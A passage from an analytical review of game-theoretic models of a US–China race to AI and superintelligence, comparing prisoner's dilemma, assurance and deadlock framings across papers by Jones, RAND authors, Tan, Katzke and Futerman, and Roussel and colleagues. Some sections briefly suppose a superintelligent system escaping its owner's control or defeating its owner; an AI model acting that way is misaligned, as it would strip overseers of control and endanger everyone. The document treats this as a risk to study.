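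The ceiling protects restraint only when the risk a lone adopter creates, c1, exceeds it. At γ = 2, a premium of 0.6 points makes defection dominate if c1 is 1. The premium has to be 2.7 points if c1 is 3, and 8.7 if c1 is 5. Above the ceiling of 7.1, no premium is enough. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, so one median is below the ceiling and the other is above it. Those estimates concern AI in general, and one adopter might create less risk.

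A state that weighs only its own people's lives accepts too much risk when both countries' interests are counted. With 10 per cent growth and γ = 2, it would adopt AI alone at any risk up to 4.9 per cent. Someone who cared equally about two countries of the same size would accept at most 2.5 per cent, since both populations bear the risk and only one gets the growth. A poorer country would accept more risk, up to 10 per cent if it had half the American level of consumption and was otherwise identical.

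Medical progress could remove the ceiling. If adopting also halves mortality, b rises to 29 at γ = 2, and the worked case becomes deadlock. If the cures spread across borders, the first adopter would still have a reason to go ahead, but a second adopter that had already received them would gain only the growth, worth about 4.

### A race whose loser shares the growth

*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, adds a rival to Jones's first model. Two teams choose how much AI to use, and the one with the higher total, including any head start, wins. The loser receives a fixed fraction of the winner's consumption, and both face the risk the winner creates. The leader uses just enough AI that the follower would rather lose than add more risk by overtaking.

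Currie's main example has γ = 1, growth of 10 per cent, a hazard of 1 per cent and a loser who gets 70 per cent of the winner's consumption. A single planner would use AI for 40 years, while a race with a head start worth 1.8 years leads to 139 years' worth of use. The chance of survival is about 25 per cent in the race and 67 per cent under the planner (the draft misprints these as 0.25% and 0.67%). Survivors of the race would be a million times richer, but expected wellbeing is 4.9, compared with 6 if nobody used AI, and both teams would have been better off holding back.

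More growth makes this race less reckless, because the loser shares in the growth and a richer follower has less reason to gamble its life for a larger share. By Currie's formula, raising growth to 20 per cent halves the AI use in the race to 70 years, almost exactly what a planner would then choose. But the result depends on the loser's share. As that share approaches zero, the AI use the leader needs to deter the follower grows without limit. Currie doubts that the United States could persuade China not to race by promising enough growth for everyone.

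### Whether states want to be rich or to be ahead

Political scientists have long disagreed about how much a state minds its rival's gains. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, criticised liberal institutionalists, who think that international institutions can help states cooperate even with no government above them. Joseph Grieco argued that they had misunderstood the realist view of why cooperation is hard. On that view, a state may refuse a deal that makes it richer because its partner would gain more and could later turn the difference into power. He wrote a state's utility as:

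U = V − s × (W − V)

V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and s is its sensitivity to the gap, for which Grieco used the letter k. In the reference game, a lone adopter finishes b + k ahead of its rival and so gains an extra s × (b + k). Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium only if:

b < (c1 − s × k) / (1 + s)

With c1 = 10, k = 8 and s = 0.5, the threshold falls from 10 to 4. At γ = 2, a premium of about five points reaches it, so even a moderate concern for position can create a prisoner's dilemma that the desire for consumption could not.

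This formula compares wellbeing, which levels off as income rises. If states care about power, what matters is probably the gap in income, which can keep growing. After 20 years, a premium of 3.8 points would make the adopter about twice as rich as its rival, and a premium of 28 points would make it more than a hundred times as rich. A state that valued every doubling of its lead equally would find explosive growth far more tempting than fast growth. The benefits of power may have a ceiling too, since a state that can already impose its will gains little from further superiority, but there is no reason for that ceiling to be as low as the one on wellbeing from consumption.

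In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), Duncan Snidal accepts that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states and is a good reason to treat their relations as a prisoner's dilemma. He finds this concern much less important when the absolute payoffs do not already form a prisoner's dilemma, and less important still with more than two competitors. The worked case only partly supports him, because at s = 0.5 a pair of states with b = 3 stays in an assurance game, but a pair with b = 5 moves into a prisoner's dilemma. His argument also gives the least reason to expect restraint when there are two dominant AI powers.

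Another way to see the dispute is through the theory of the firm, in which economists assume that a firm maximises profit whether it is a monopoly or has many competitors, and explain its behaviour by the market it faces. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, treats states the same way, tracing their concern for relative gains to the constraints they face instead of to their preferences. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay that draws the comparison with firms, concludes that we should explain the strength of this concern instead of assuming it. For example, an income gap that alarms a state when attack is easy would be harmless if defence were easy.

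Under Robert Powell's approach, fear matters more than greed, because the utility function that caps gains also makes losses severe. At γ = 2, halving consumption lowers wellbeing from 6 to 5, a loss as large as the gain from raising today's consumption to infinity. A state that expects defeat to impoverish it therefore faces a very large k. As before, a large k makes an assurance game more fragile but gives the state no reason to adopt first, unless a lead also protects it from dangers that would remain under mutual restraint.

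A prisoner's dilemma requires that reason to adopt first. With γ = 2 and c1 = 10, consumption can supply at most 7.1 of the 10 units required, so leaders would have to accept nearly three extra percentage points of extinction risk just to be ahead. With γ = 3, they would have to accept more than seven. With c1 = 3 and γ = 2, RAND's mean premium would be enough even if leaders didn't care about being ahead. Anyone who calls the AI race a prisoner's dilemma is therefore assuming a low risk from a lone adopter, a γ close to 1, large gains in life expectancy or a strong desire for supremacy.

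## RAND's two-country race and the line between dilemma and coordination

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that race mainly because each wants to be first. Both are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Despite the title, the countries can end up in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, which they call a coordination game. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, credit the model with bridging the two sides of the debate over which of these games the race is.

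### Where the line falls

Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The baseline pace is only mild restraint, because exactly one of the countries will build AGI whatever they choose. The first mover receives A, and the second mover receives B, which is still valuable because that country can adopt what the first has built.

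If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other still gets there first with probability x, which is below one half. Any acceleration costs both countries c when AGI arrives, and the cost is the same whether one of them accelerated or both did. It covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. The expected payoffs are:

- R = 0.5A + 0.5B
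- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c
- P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c

Accelerating against a restrained rival pays, so that T exceeds R, when:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left-hand side, which can be called the racing gain, is the first-mover advantage, A − B, multiplied by the increase in a country's chance of being first if it accelerates alone. When the racing gain exceeds c, acceleration dominates and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is larger, a country whose rival restrains does better by restraining too. Mutual acceleration is an equilibrium in both cases, because a country with an accelerating rival incurs c whatever it does and improves its chance of being first by accelerating too.

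If A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.2, accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 80 per cent. Being first is worth 60 more than being second, so the racing gain is 18. If B rises to 80, the racing gain falls to 6.

| B | c | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 78 | 70 | 60 | 42 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 40 | 24 | 64 | 70 | 46 | 28 | Assurance game |
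| 80 | 10 | 86 | 90 | 80 | 74 | Assurance game |

Raising B ends the dilemma at c = 10, even though the two countries together now have more to win (180 instead of 140). If A were 1,000 and B were 940, the line would be back at 18, because only the gap between first and second matters. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could be worth $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year to the world economy, but in their model, any part of this that a country would receive whether it finished first or second has no effect on its choice.

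The gap depends partly on whether a lead lasts, which Sytsma's simulations left open, and on what a country can do with AGI. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) cautions that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence.

The gain from racing cannot exceed half the gap between A and B, because acceleration can at most raise a country's chance of being first from one half to one. With A = 100 and B = 40, mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium whenever c is above 30, however much acceleration raises that chance.

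The prize's total size is irrelevant only if c stays the same as the prize grows. Suppose acceleration brings a chance r of a disaster that destroys everything both countries would have gained. With A = 100 and B = 40, accelerating alone is worth (1 − r) × 88, against 70 for mutual restraint, so restraint is an equilibrium once r is above about 20 per cent. With A = 1,000 and B = 940, accelerating alone is worth (1 − r) × 988, against 970, and a risk of 2 per cent is enough. A large prize that both countries will share then favours restraint, because they have more to lose. Abraham and colleagues mention links between costs and rewards as a possible extension.

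They also describe mutual restraint in the coordination game as just as stable as mutual acceleration. Both are equilibria, but restraint requires more trust. A country should restrain only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is at least the racing gain divided by c. With a racing gain of 18 and c = 24, that is 75 per cent. Acceleration stays risk-dominant until c reaches 36, twice the racing gain. Restraint also requires both countries to believe the risk is high. If one thinks c is 10, it will accelerate, and a rival that knows this should accelerate too, even if it thinks c is 24.

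### Why the countries never reach deadlock

Deadlock, in which both sides prefer mutual acceleration to mutual restraint, can't happen here. When one country accelerates alone, it gains 18 before the shared cost and its rival loses 18. When both accelerate, these effects cancel, so each again has an even chance of being first but is worse off by c than under mutual restraint.

This follows from the odd assumption that acceleration changes who builds AGI but not when it arrives or how much it is worth. A country that restrains gives up a better chance of being first, but no growth that both countries could have had. The growth premium enters only as part of A − B.

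Suppose the premium also includes extra income h, which a country gains by accelerating and its rival does not lose. In the reference game's terms, b is then the racing gain plus h, and k is the racing gain alone. With a racing gain of 18 and c = 24, the game is an assurance game while h is below 6, a prisoner's dilemma from 6 to 24 and deadlock above 24. So a country that would not race for position alone might race for both position and growth.

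Other models begin in deadlock. In each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn 1 each. An unsafe player also runs a private risk of losing everything at the end of the race. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, and two who are always unsafe expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. Mutual safety is therefore better for both once the risk exceeds about 13 per cent.

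Chicken is also impossible in the RAND model as long as c is positive. The appendix suggests that it could arise if the restrained country were more likely to be first (x above 0.5) and second place were worth more than first (B above A), but then both brackets in the racing gain are negative, so their product is positive and accelerating is still the best reply to an accelerating rival. Chicken could more plausibly arise as it does in the reference game, where the second adopter adds more risk than the first. Abraham and colleagues do not model a shared cost that rises when both countries accelerate, and leave it for future work.

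### Growth before AGI arrives

Abraham and colleagues account for growth more directly in a second version of the game, played over many rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries receive interim returns from ordinary AI progress. Each gets C if both restrain and D if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets F and the other gets E. When AGI arrives, they receive the payoffs from the one-shot game and the race ends.

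At first, each country picks a pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives. If u is its payoff from the one-shot game and v its interim return, its long-run payoff q satisfies:

q = (1 − p) × u + p × (v + q)

Solving this gives q = u + (p / (1 − p)) × v. The fraction is the number of rounds of interim returns that the country can expect before AGI, which is nine when p = 0.9 and one when p = 0.5. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium if:

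((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

Suppose again that the racing gain is 18 and c is 24. A country that accelerates alone loses 6 on the race, so restraint holds as long as its extra interim returns total less than 6. At p = 0.9, it expects to collect those returns nine times, so a gain above about 0.67 a round breaks restraint. At p = 0.5, the gain must be above 6 a round. If c is only 10, accelerating alone gains 8 on the race, and restraint holds only if the interim returns favour the baseline pace by enough to outweigh that gain.

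| p | Expected rounds of interim returns | Largest interim gain from accelerating that restraint survives (c = 24) | Smallest interim loss from accelerating that restraint needs (c = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Abraham and colleagues list a high p among the conditions that make cooperation easier, reasoning that interim returns then matter more. This is true in the last column, where the racing gain exceeds c and a small interim reward for restraint can add up over a long wait. The claim fails when c exceeds the racing gain. Restraint is then already an equilibrium without interim returns, and a longer wait can only undermine it, because the rewards of acceleration have more time to add up.

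A growth premium from AI suggests that F is larger than C, which would make a long wait harmful. The opposite could hold if a crash programme took chips and engineers away from products that people already pay for. Abraham and colleagues note evidence that the United States may be focusing on frontier models while China focuses on spreading AI through its economy. If frontier research crowds out wider adoption, the baseline pace might bring more income until AGI arrives.

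The interim returns are also the same in every round, whereas a growth premium accumulates. Suppose that accelerating alone brings an extra y in the first round, 2y in the second, 3y in the third and so on. The expected total is y × p / (1 − p)², or 90y at p = 0.9. With c = 24, restraint now fails once y is above about 0.07, a tenth of the earlier limit. At p = 0.5, the total is 2y and the limit is 3. If a round is a year, p = 0.9 means expecting AGI in about ten years, and p = 0.5 means expecting it in about two. Growth before AGI therefore matters a great deal to a government that expects a long wait, while a government that expects AGI very soon should care mostly about coming first and about the risk.

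### Punishing the country that defects

So far, neither country reacts to what the other does. When a prisoner's dilemma has a known last round, reacting does not help. Both sides defect in the last round because no punishment can follow it, which leaves nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the start. When nobody knows which round is the last, patient players can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish defection. Abraham and colleagues analyse a threat called a grim trigger, in which both countries restrain until one accelerates, and from the next round both accelerate for good. After rearrangement, their condition for restraint is:

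c + (p / (1 − p)) × (C − D) > (1 − p) × (0.5 − x)(A − B) + p × (F − D)

The right-hand side is what a defector gains in the one round before its rival responds, and the left-hand side is what it loses because both countries then accelerate until AGI arrives.

If interim returns are the same whatever the countries do, the condition is that c exceeds (1 − p) times the racing gain. With a racing gain of 18, the dividing line falls from 18 to 9 at p = 0.5 and to 1.8 at p = 0.9. Two countries with c = 10, which would face a prisoner's dilemma if they chose only once, can therefore restrain. The threat also lets restraint survive larger interim gains from defection. At c = 24 and p = 0.9, with C equal to D, restraint holds until a lone defector's interim gain reaches almost 25 a round, compared with 0.67 if the rival never reacts.

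The trigger is a much weaker deterrent when both countries would grow faster by accelerating. If D exceeds C by 3 a round, the extra growth adds up to 27 over the nine expected rounds at p = 0.9, which is more than c. The game is then a deadlock, and carrying out the threat would leave both sides better off. Abraham and colleagues conclude that when p is large enough, stable cooperation is possible as long as C is larger than D. A growth premium that both countries can enjoy at once makes D larger than C, and a large enough p then makes cooperation impossible.

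The model also assumes that a country that accelerates loses its lead after one round if AGI has not arrived, because its rival speeds up too. In practice, a defector might keep part of its head start or hide its work for several rounds. If the advantage lasts m rounds and interim returns are equal, restraint requires c to exceed (1 − p^m) times the racing gain. With c = 10 and a racing gain of 18, restraint survives an advantage of up to seven rounds at p = 0.9, but only one round at p = 0.5. Punishment is therefore least useful when AGI is close, unless countries can detect cheating almost at once. Abraham and colleagues argue that restraint needs reliable verification, partly because a country cannot punish a breach it has not noticed.

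The threat must also be credible, that is, a country must prefer to accelerate once its rival has. Abraham and colleagues assume this. At p = 0.9 and with a racing gain of 18, the condition fails if staying at the baseline pace while its rival accelerates earns a country over 2 more per round than accelerating too. This could happen if imitation is easy. The country meant to punish would then do better by copying its rival's advances, so the rival would have less to fear from defecting.

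### Restraint after the race has started

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, objects that the RAND game describes countries before they begin to race. Once they are racing, he argues, each side should assume its rival will accelerate, and then even a huge shared risk does not deter it from accelerating too.

His argument compares the first country to deploy AGI with the one that follows. Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, m the share of the value that goes to the follower, π the probability that AGI is safe and L the loss to each side from a disaster. The payoffs are:

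- Leader: π × (1 − m) × V − (1 − π) × L − I
- Follower: π × m × V − (1 − π) × L

The expected loss is the same in both payoffs, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Leading is better than following whenever V exceeds I / (π × (1 − 2m)). If I = 10, π = 0.8 and the winner takes everything, that threshold is 12.5. But if L is 100, the leader's expected payoff is positive only when V exceeds 37.5. Between 12.5 and 37.5, each side would rather lead than follow even though leading has a negative expected payoff. Tan calls this range the suicide region. Raising L to 1,000 moves its upper end to about 263 and leaves its lower end at 12.5.

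The same cancellation occurs in the RAND model, where c makes no difference to a country whose rival is accelerating. The disagreement is about whether a rival's acceleration is inevitable. If both sides could wait, and waiting were worth nothing to either, a country would deploy first only when V exceeded 37.5, and a larger potential disaster would raise that threshold. Tan's result shows that risk cannot restrain a country that does not expect its rival to hold back, but it does not show that two countries with a working agreement would ignore the risk.

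Tan's proposal to share the prize works in either setting. In the example with L = 100, promising the follower 40 per cent of AGI's value is just enough to eliminate the suicide region. In the RAND model, the equivalent is to raise B relative to A. The follower would have to believe the promise, since the winner could try to keep everything once it had AGI.

### Sabotage when cooperation brings the most growth

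In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Philip Root (2026) begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation yields the highest economic growth, yet the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, so faster growth under cooperation does not make restraint easy.

Concern for relative position can produce this combination. In an invented example, both countries grow by 5 per cent if they cooperate and by 2 per cent if they sabotage each other. If only one sabotages, it grows by 4 per cent and its victim by 1 per cent. Two countries that cared only about their own growth would be in an assurance game, since 5 is better than 4. If each also cares about the gap between them, with s = 0.5 in Grieco's formula, the lone saboteur's payoff rises to 5.5 and its victim's falls to −0.5, while the other two payoffs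 don't change. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, even though both countries grow more slowly with any sabotage than with mutual cooperation.

Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough, and each makes the competition worse. Repeated play has the opposite effect in Abraham and colleagues' grim trigger, which depends on the victim of a defection still being able to respond in the next round. A country defeated by a decisive weapon or a disabling strike can't respond, which gives its rival a reason to move first.

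Root finds conditions for cooperation only when including risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems. These risks play the same role as c. In the invented example, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game again if there is a shared cost above 0.5 whenever either country chooses sabotage. Even with a cost of 1, a country should cooperate only if it is at least 83 per cent sure that its rival will. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the same RAND centre that published Abraham and colleagues' report, Mazarr addresses this lack of trust by proposing mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

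## The argument that restraint serves self-interest, tested on unequal rivals

In RAND's two-country model, the country that comes first benefits, and the only harm comes from rushing to get there. Katzke and Futerman argue that winning a race to superintelligence is itself dangerous.

Katzke and Futerman begin by granting advocates of an American race their assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent, and that states know this and care most about survival. If so, a rival that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack data centres and chip plants before the project succeeds. A system able to defeat any army could also defeat its owner's. It would also have to improve very fast to outrun every competitor, leaving little time to learn how to control it. Even if control holds, the few people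 in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over everyone else at home, so a successful American project could end the liberal democracy it was meant to defend. Katzke and Futerman therefore call the race a trust dilemma.

### How much trust the argument needs

In terms of the four payoffs, the chance of restraint by the rival that an assurance game requires is:

(P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

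Katzke and Futerman illustrate their trust dilemma with R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. (Their table swaps T and S, which would make restraint dominant.) With these numbers, restraint pays if a state is only about 11 per cent sure that its rival will also hold back, which fits their view that verification could be far from perfect and still work.

In another, much less encouraging example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state concerned only with survival would go ahead.

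To extend the example, count survival with independence as 1 and everything else as 0, and give each side an even chance of winning if both race. Then R = 1, T = 0.9, P = 0.45 and S = 0, and a state should hold back only if it is at least 82 per cent sure that its rival will. If the risk of losing control is 1 per cent, it must be 98 per cent sure. The game is an assurance game at any risk above zero, so Katzke and Futerman are right about its type. But they also claim that a wide gap between the payoffs from mutual restraint and mutual racing lowers the trust required. Here the gap is wide (1 against 0.45), yet the trust required is still high, because a state that fears conquest gains so much from racing when its rival races.

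In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) try to show that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma by changing the payoffs one at a time. They start with T = 4 for racing alone, R = 3 for mutual restraint, P = 2 for mutual racing and S = 0 for holding back alone. They first lower P to 1 because they think a race is dangerous, but the dilemma remains because T is still above R. They then lower T to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate anyone. A rival only slightly behind may be able to defend itself, and spies can steal a finished model.

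With T equal to R, a state gains nothing by racing against a restrained rival. It still does better by racing if its rival races, so it would be indifferent between racing and restraint only if it were certain that the rival would hold back. A stronger version of the argument would apply the dangers to a lone racer as well, which would push T below R. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum instead stress that a state can influence its rival, because racing makes the other side more likely to race, while deterrence and cooperation make it less likely. They take no position on what to do about a rival that will race regardless.

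### A state that trusts its own control

The argument also works with loss of control as the only danger. Suppose that building superintelligence alone brings a gain w if control holds and a loss d if it fails, which happens with probability p. If neither side builds it, nothing changes. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium when:

p ≥ w / (w + d)

If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the risk has to be at least 50 per cent. A risk of 10 per cent is enough if disaster is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Jones's ceiling of 7.1 per cent, for a society with γ = 2 and the prospect of infinite consumption, corresponds to a disaster about 13 times as bad as winning is good. As in the reference game, the harm of losing to a rival does not appear in the condition.

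One objection is that p is the racer's own estimate of the risk from its own project. A government that puts p at 2 per cent, with a disaster 13 times as bad as winning is good, would expect to gain from racing alone. Restraint would then serve the self-interest only of states that doubt they can race and stay in control. Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is more likely if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, but they take no position on how likely it is overall.

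The argument about war in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) does not depend on control, though. Rendall and colleagues see only three ways to race without a serious risk of attack: the rival has not understood what superintelligence means, the project stays secret, or the rival believes it can still win. The last of these undermines a well-known case for racing. As they recount, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a comfortable American lead could make room for safety, because the leader could use part of it to make the system controllable. But a lead large enough for that would also convince the rival that it could no longer win, which would give it a reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington would also have to want to use its lead for safety.

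They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that an attack would come. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and neither seems likely to go to war over research that looks harmless. Clear signs that the other side's AI was rapidly improving itself could change that. A confident leader who thinks an attack unlikely therefore still faces a prisoner's dilemma. The danger to democracy may not deter such a leader either, because the people who would gain power at home are among those deciding whether to race.

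Fear of falling behind, as well as confidence, can lead officials to accept the risk. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were lagging behind a rival. This is compatible with an assurance game. Such officials race because they expect the other side to race, and they might stop if they could be sure it had stopped.

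### The frontrunner's choice

RAND's dividing line between the two games applies to equal countries. Roussel and colleagues, in a preprint without peer review, let one of them be ahead. A frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or to pause, and the contest ends when one of them builds superintelligence. The choice depends on four quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead. It is zero at parity.
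- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, so the winner takes everything when W = 1.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, falls on both sides. If C = 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how easily the side that is behind can win anyway.

When both sides make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half when the two are level. The winner causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time if it raced and never if it paused. Racing against a pausing rival multiplies a side's odds of winning by e^B, where B = 0.15/σ.

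Suppose the laggard pauses. Let P′ be the frontrunner's chance of winning if it races. Its expected payoffs are:

- Pause: P + (1 − P) × (1 − W)
- Race: P′ × (0.85 − 0.15 × C) + (1 − P′) × (1 − W)

Setting pausing at least equal to racing and collecting terms gives:

0.15 × (1 + C) ≥ W × (1 − P/P′)

The left-hand side is the expected loss attached to each win by racing, since a catastrophe costs the state both the prize and C. On the right, 1 − P/P′ is the share of the racer's wins that it would not have had by pausing, and W is what each of those extra wins is worth. Solving for C and substituting for P′ gives the frontrunner's threshold:

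C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − P) × (1 − e^(−B)) − 1

At parity, a state that is almost certain to win by racing alone gets half its wins from racing. In that limit, when W = 1, it pauses only if C is at least 2.33 times the value of a safe win (0.5/0.15 − 1). When W = 0.7, the threshold is 1.33. Both thresholds are lower if racing helps less, falling to 1.59 and 0.81 at σ = 0.1.

Jones's model can convert these thresholds into growth premiums. If W = 1 and the loser gets no growth from AI but is otherwise unaffected, a state with C = 2.33 would accept a 30 per cent risk of extinction for the growth that AI brings. When γ is 1, accepting that risk takes a premium of about six percentage points a year, so equal rivals race if the premium is larger, but when γ is 2, no premium is large enough. C is lower if losing is worse than having no AI. A state that considers defeat as bad as extinction has C =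 0, and at parity it would race alone at any risk below 50 per cent.

Katzke and Futerman's survival-minded state places exactly this value on defeat, yet it would hold back if it trusted its rival. The conclusions differ because Katzke and Futerman take a pause to mean that nobody builds superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues assume that someone always builds it, and that a mutual pause only ensures the winner does so safely. Their "moratorium" is therefore closer to a slow, careful race, in which each side must still accept its chance of losing.

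### Four regions, and the laggard's temptation

The laggard's threshold for pausing when the frontrunner pauses has the same form, with P in place of 1 − P. Since P is the larger of the two, the laggard needs a higher C before it will pause. Each side also has a threshold for pausing while its rival races:

C ≥ (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (rival's chance of winning) × (e^B − 1) − 1

Here, the rival's chance of winning is the one it has when both sides make the same choice. Together, the four thresholds divide the possible cases into four regions:

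- In preemption, both race, and this is the only equilibrium.
- In trust, both racing and both pausing are equilibria, so it is an assurance game.
- In subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.
- In harmony, both pause, and this is the only equilibrium.

The following values of C come from the paper's formulas with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Harmony |
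|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | None | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | None | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | None | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, preemption is hardest to end when the frontrunner's chance is about 79 per cent, where C has to exceed 3.1. They write instead that preemption dominates near parity, where they say the temptation to cut corners peaks. As the gap opens, the laggard becomes harder to restrain, and preemption survives at higher values of C. Beyond 79 per cent, the frontrunner is willing to pause alone, and preemption shrinks. A mutual pause, however, keeps getting harder to sustain as the lead grows, because C must be above the laggard's threshold, which rises from 1.6 at parity towards 4.2 for a very large lead.

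The bottom row, where C = 2.5, is an example of subversion. If both pause, the laggard wins 12 per cent of the time, and since losing is worth nothing, its expected payoff is 0.12. Racing raises its chance of winning to 38 per cent, but the risk of catastrophe lowers the average value of a win from 1 to 0.475. The laggard still does better by racing, with an expected payoff of 0.18, because its chance of winning a safe contest is so low.

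The frontrunner can anticipate this and still prefers to pause. If it pauses, it wins 62 per cent of the time, always safely, and the overall chance of catastrophe is about 6 per cent. If it raced too, it would win 88 per cent of the time, but the chance of catastrophe would rise to 15 per cent whoever won. Its expected payoff is 0.48 from pausing and 0.37 from racing.

The laggard in this example would pause if losing safely were worth a quarter of a safe win, much as Tan's follower stops rushing once it is promised part of the prize. Even a laggard that rejects a slower race, which it would probably lose, might accept a moratorium in which neither side builds superintelligence. If each side valued that outcome at half a safe win, neither would gain by racing alone, which would yield 0.18 for the laggard and 0.46 for the frontrunner.

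Roussel and colleagues report, and the thresholds confirm, that a smaller winner's advantage allows a pause. To illustrate the effect, they refer readers to two plots that both have W = 1 and differ only in σ. The effect appears instead in the plot with W = 0.7.

### What doubt about the technology does

Roussel and colleagues also find that doubt about whether superintelligence can be built makes a pause rational under a wider range of conditions. When σ rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the cost needed for a mutual pause at parity falls from 1.59 to 0.76. With the lead from the bottom row of the table, it falls from 3.6 to 1.6.

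This result is more about luck than feasibility. The two sides' chances of winning add up to one however large σ is, so one of them always builds superintelligence. A larger σ means that effort has less influence on which one does. Being the only side to race multiplies a state's odds by 4.5 at σ = 0.1 but only doubles them at σ = 0.2, so at the higher σ the state takes the same 15 per cent risk for a smaller improvement in its chances.

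Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible has a different effect. If racing and pausing would have the same payoff should it prove impossible, that payoff counts equally on both sides of the comparison and the doubt changes no threshold. The doubt matters only if racing has some effect even when it fails. If racing only costs money, doubt strengthens the case for a pause, because the state may be spending for nothing. If racing brings economic growth along the way, doubt strengthens the case for racing, because the state keeps the growth even if superintelligence never arrives. A growth premium from ordinary AI progress can therefore reverse the finding, even when the size of the premium is known.

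### The 15 per cent risk and the yes-or-no choice

The 15 per cent figure is a judgement based on differing results from surveys of AI researchers, none of which produced that exact number. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes about as bad as extinction. Respondents to an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent.

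The thresholds are sensitive to the risk assigned to racing. At parity, with W = 1 and a lone racer almost sure to win, the required C is 9 if racing carries a 5 per cent risk, 4 at 10 per cent and 0.67 at 30 per cent. Survey respondents also estimated the risk from AI in general, whereas the model requires the extra risk that racing adds to a careful project. In the model, the careful project has no risk. If a state that paused still had a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe when it won, C would have to be 3.75 instead of 2.33.

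Allowing only two choices also makes a pause look more stable than it may be. Roussel and colleagues defend this simplification by arguing that governments make coarse decisions, and they suggest a middle option as an extension. But a government could formally observe a pause while reducing safety slightly. In the model, small cuts in safety are the most tempting because the first ones add the most chance of winning per unit of risk. At parity with σ = 0.1 and W = 1, a state resists the full race once C reaches 1.59, but resists a very small cut in safety only once C reaches 4. Between those values, a mutual pause is an equilibrium only because the model excludes small cuts.

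The model's contest also ends when one side builds the first superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might still build its own, which would add a risk that their payoffs leave out. They expect extra competitors to narrow the range of conditions under which a pause is rational.

### What states appear to believe

C depends on what governments believe. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite open letters from researchers and two polls from 2023. YouGov found that 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and Reuters/Ipsos found that 61 per cent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. They also cite the Biden administration's executive order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and the new government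 institutes for AI safety.

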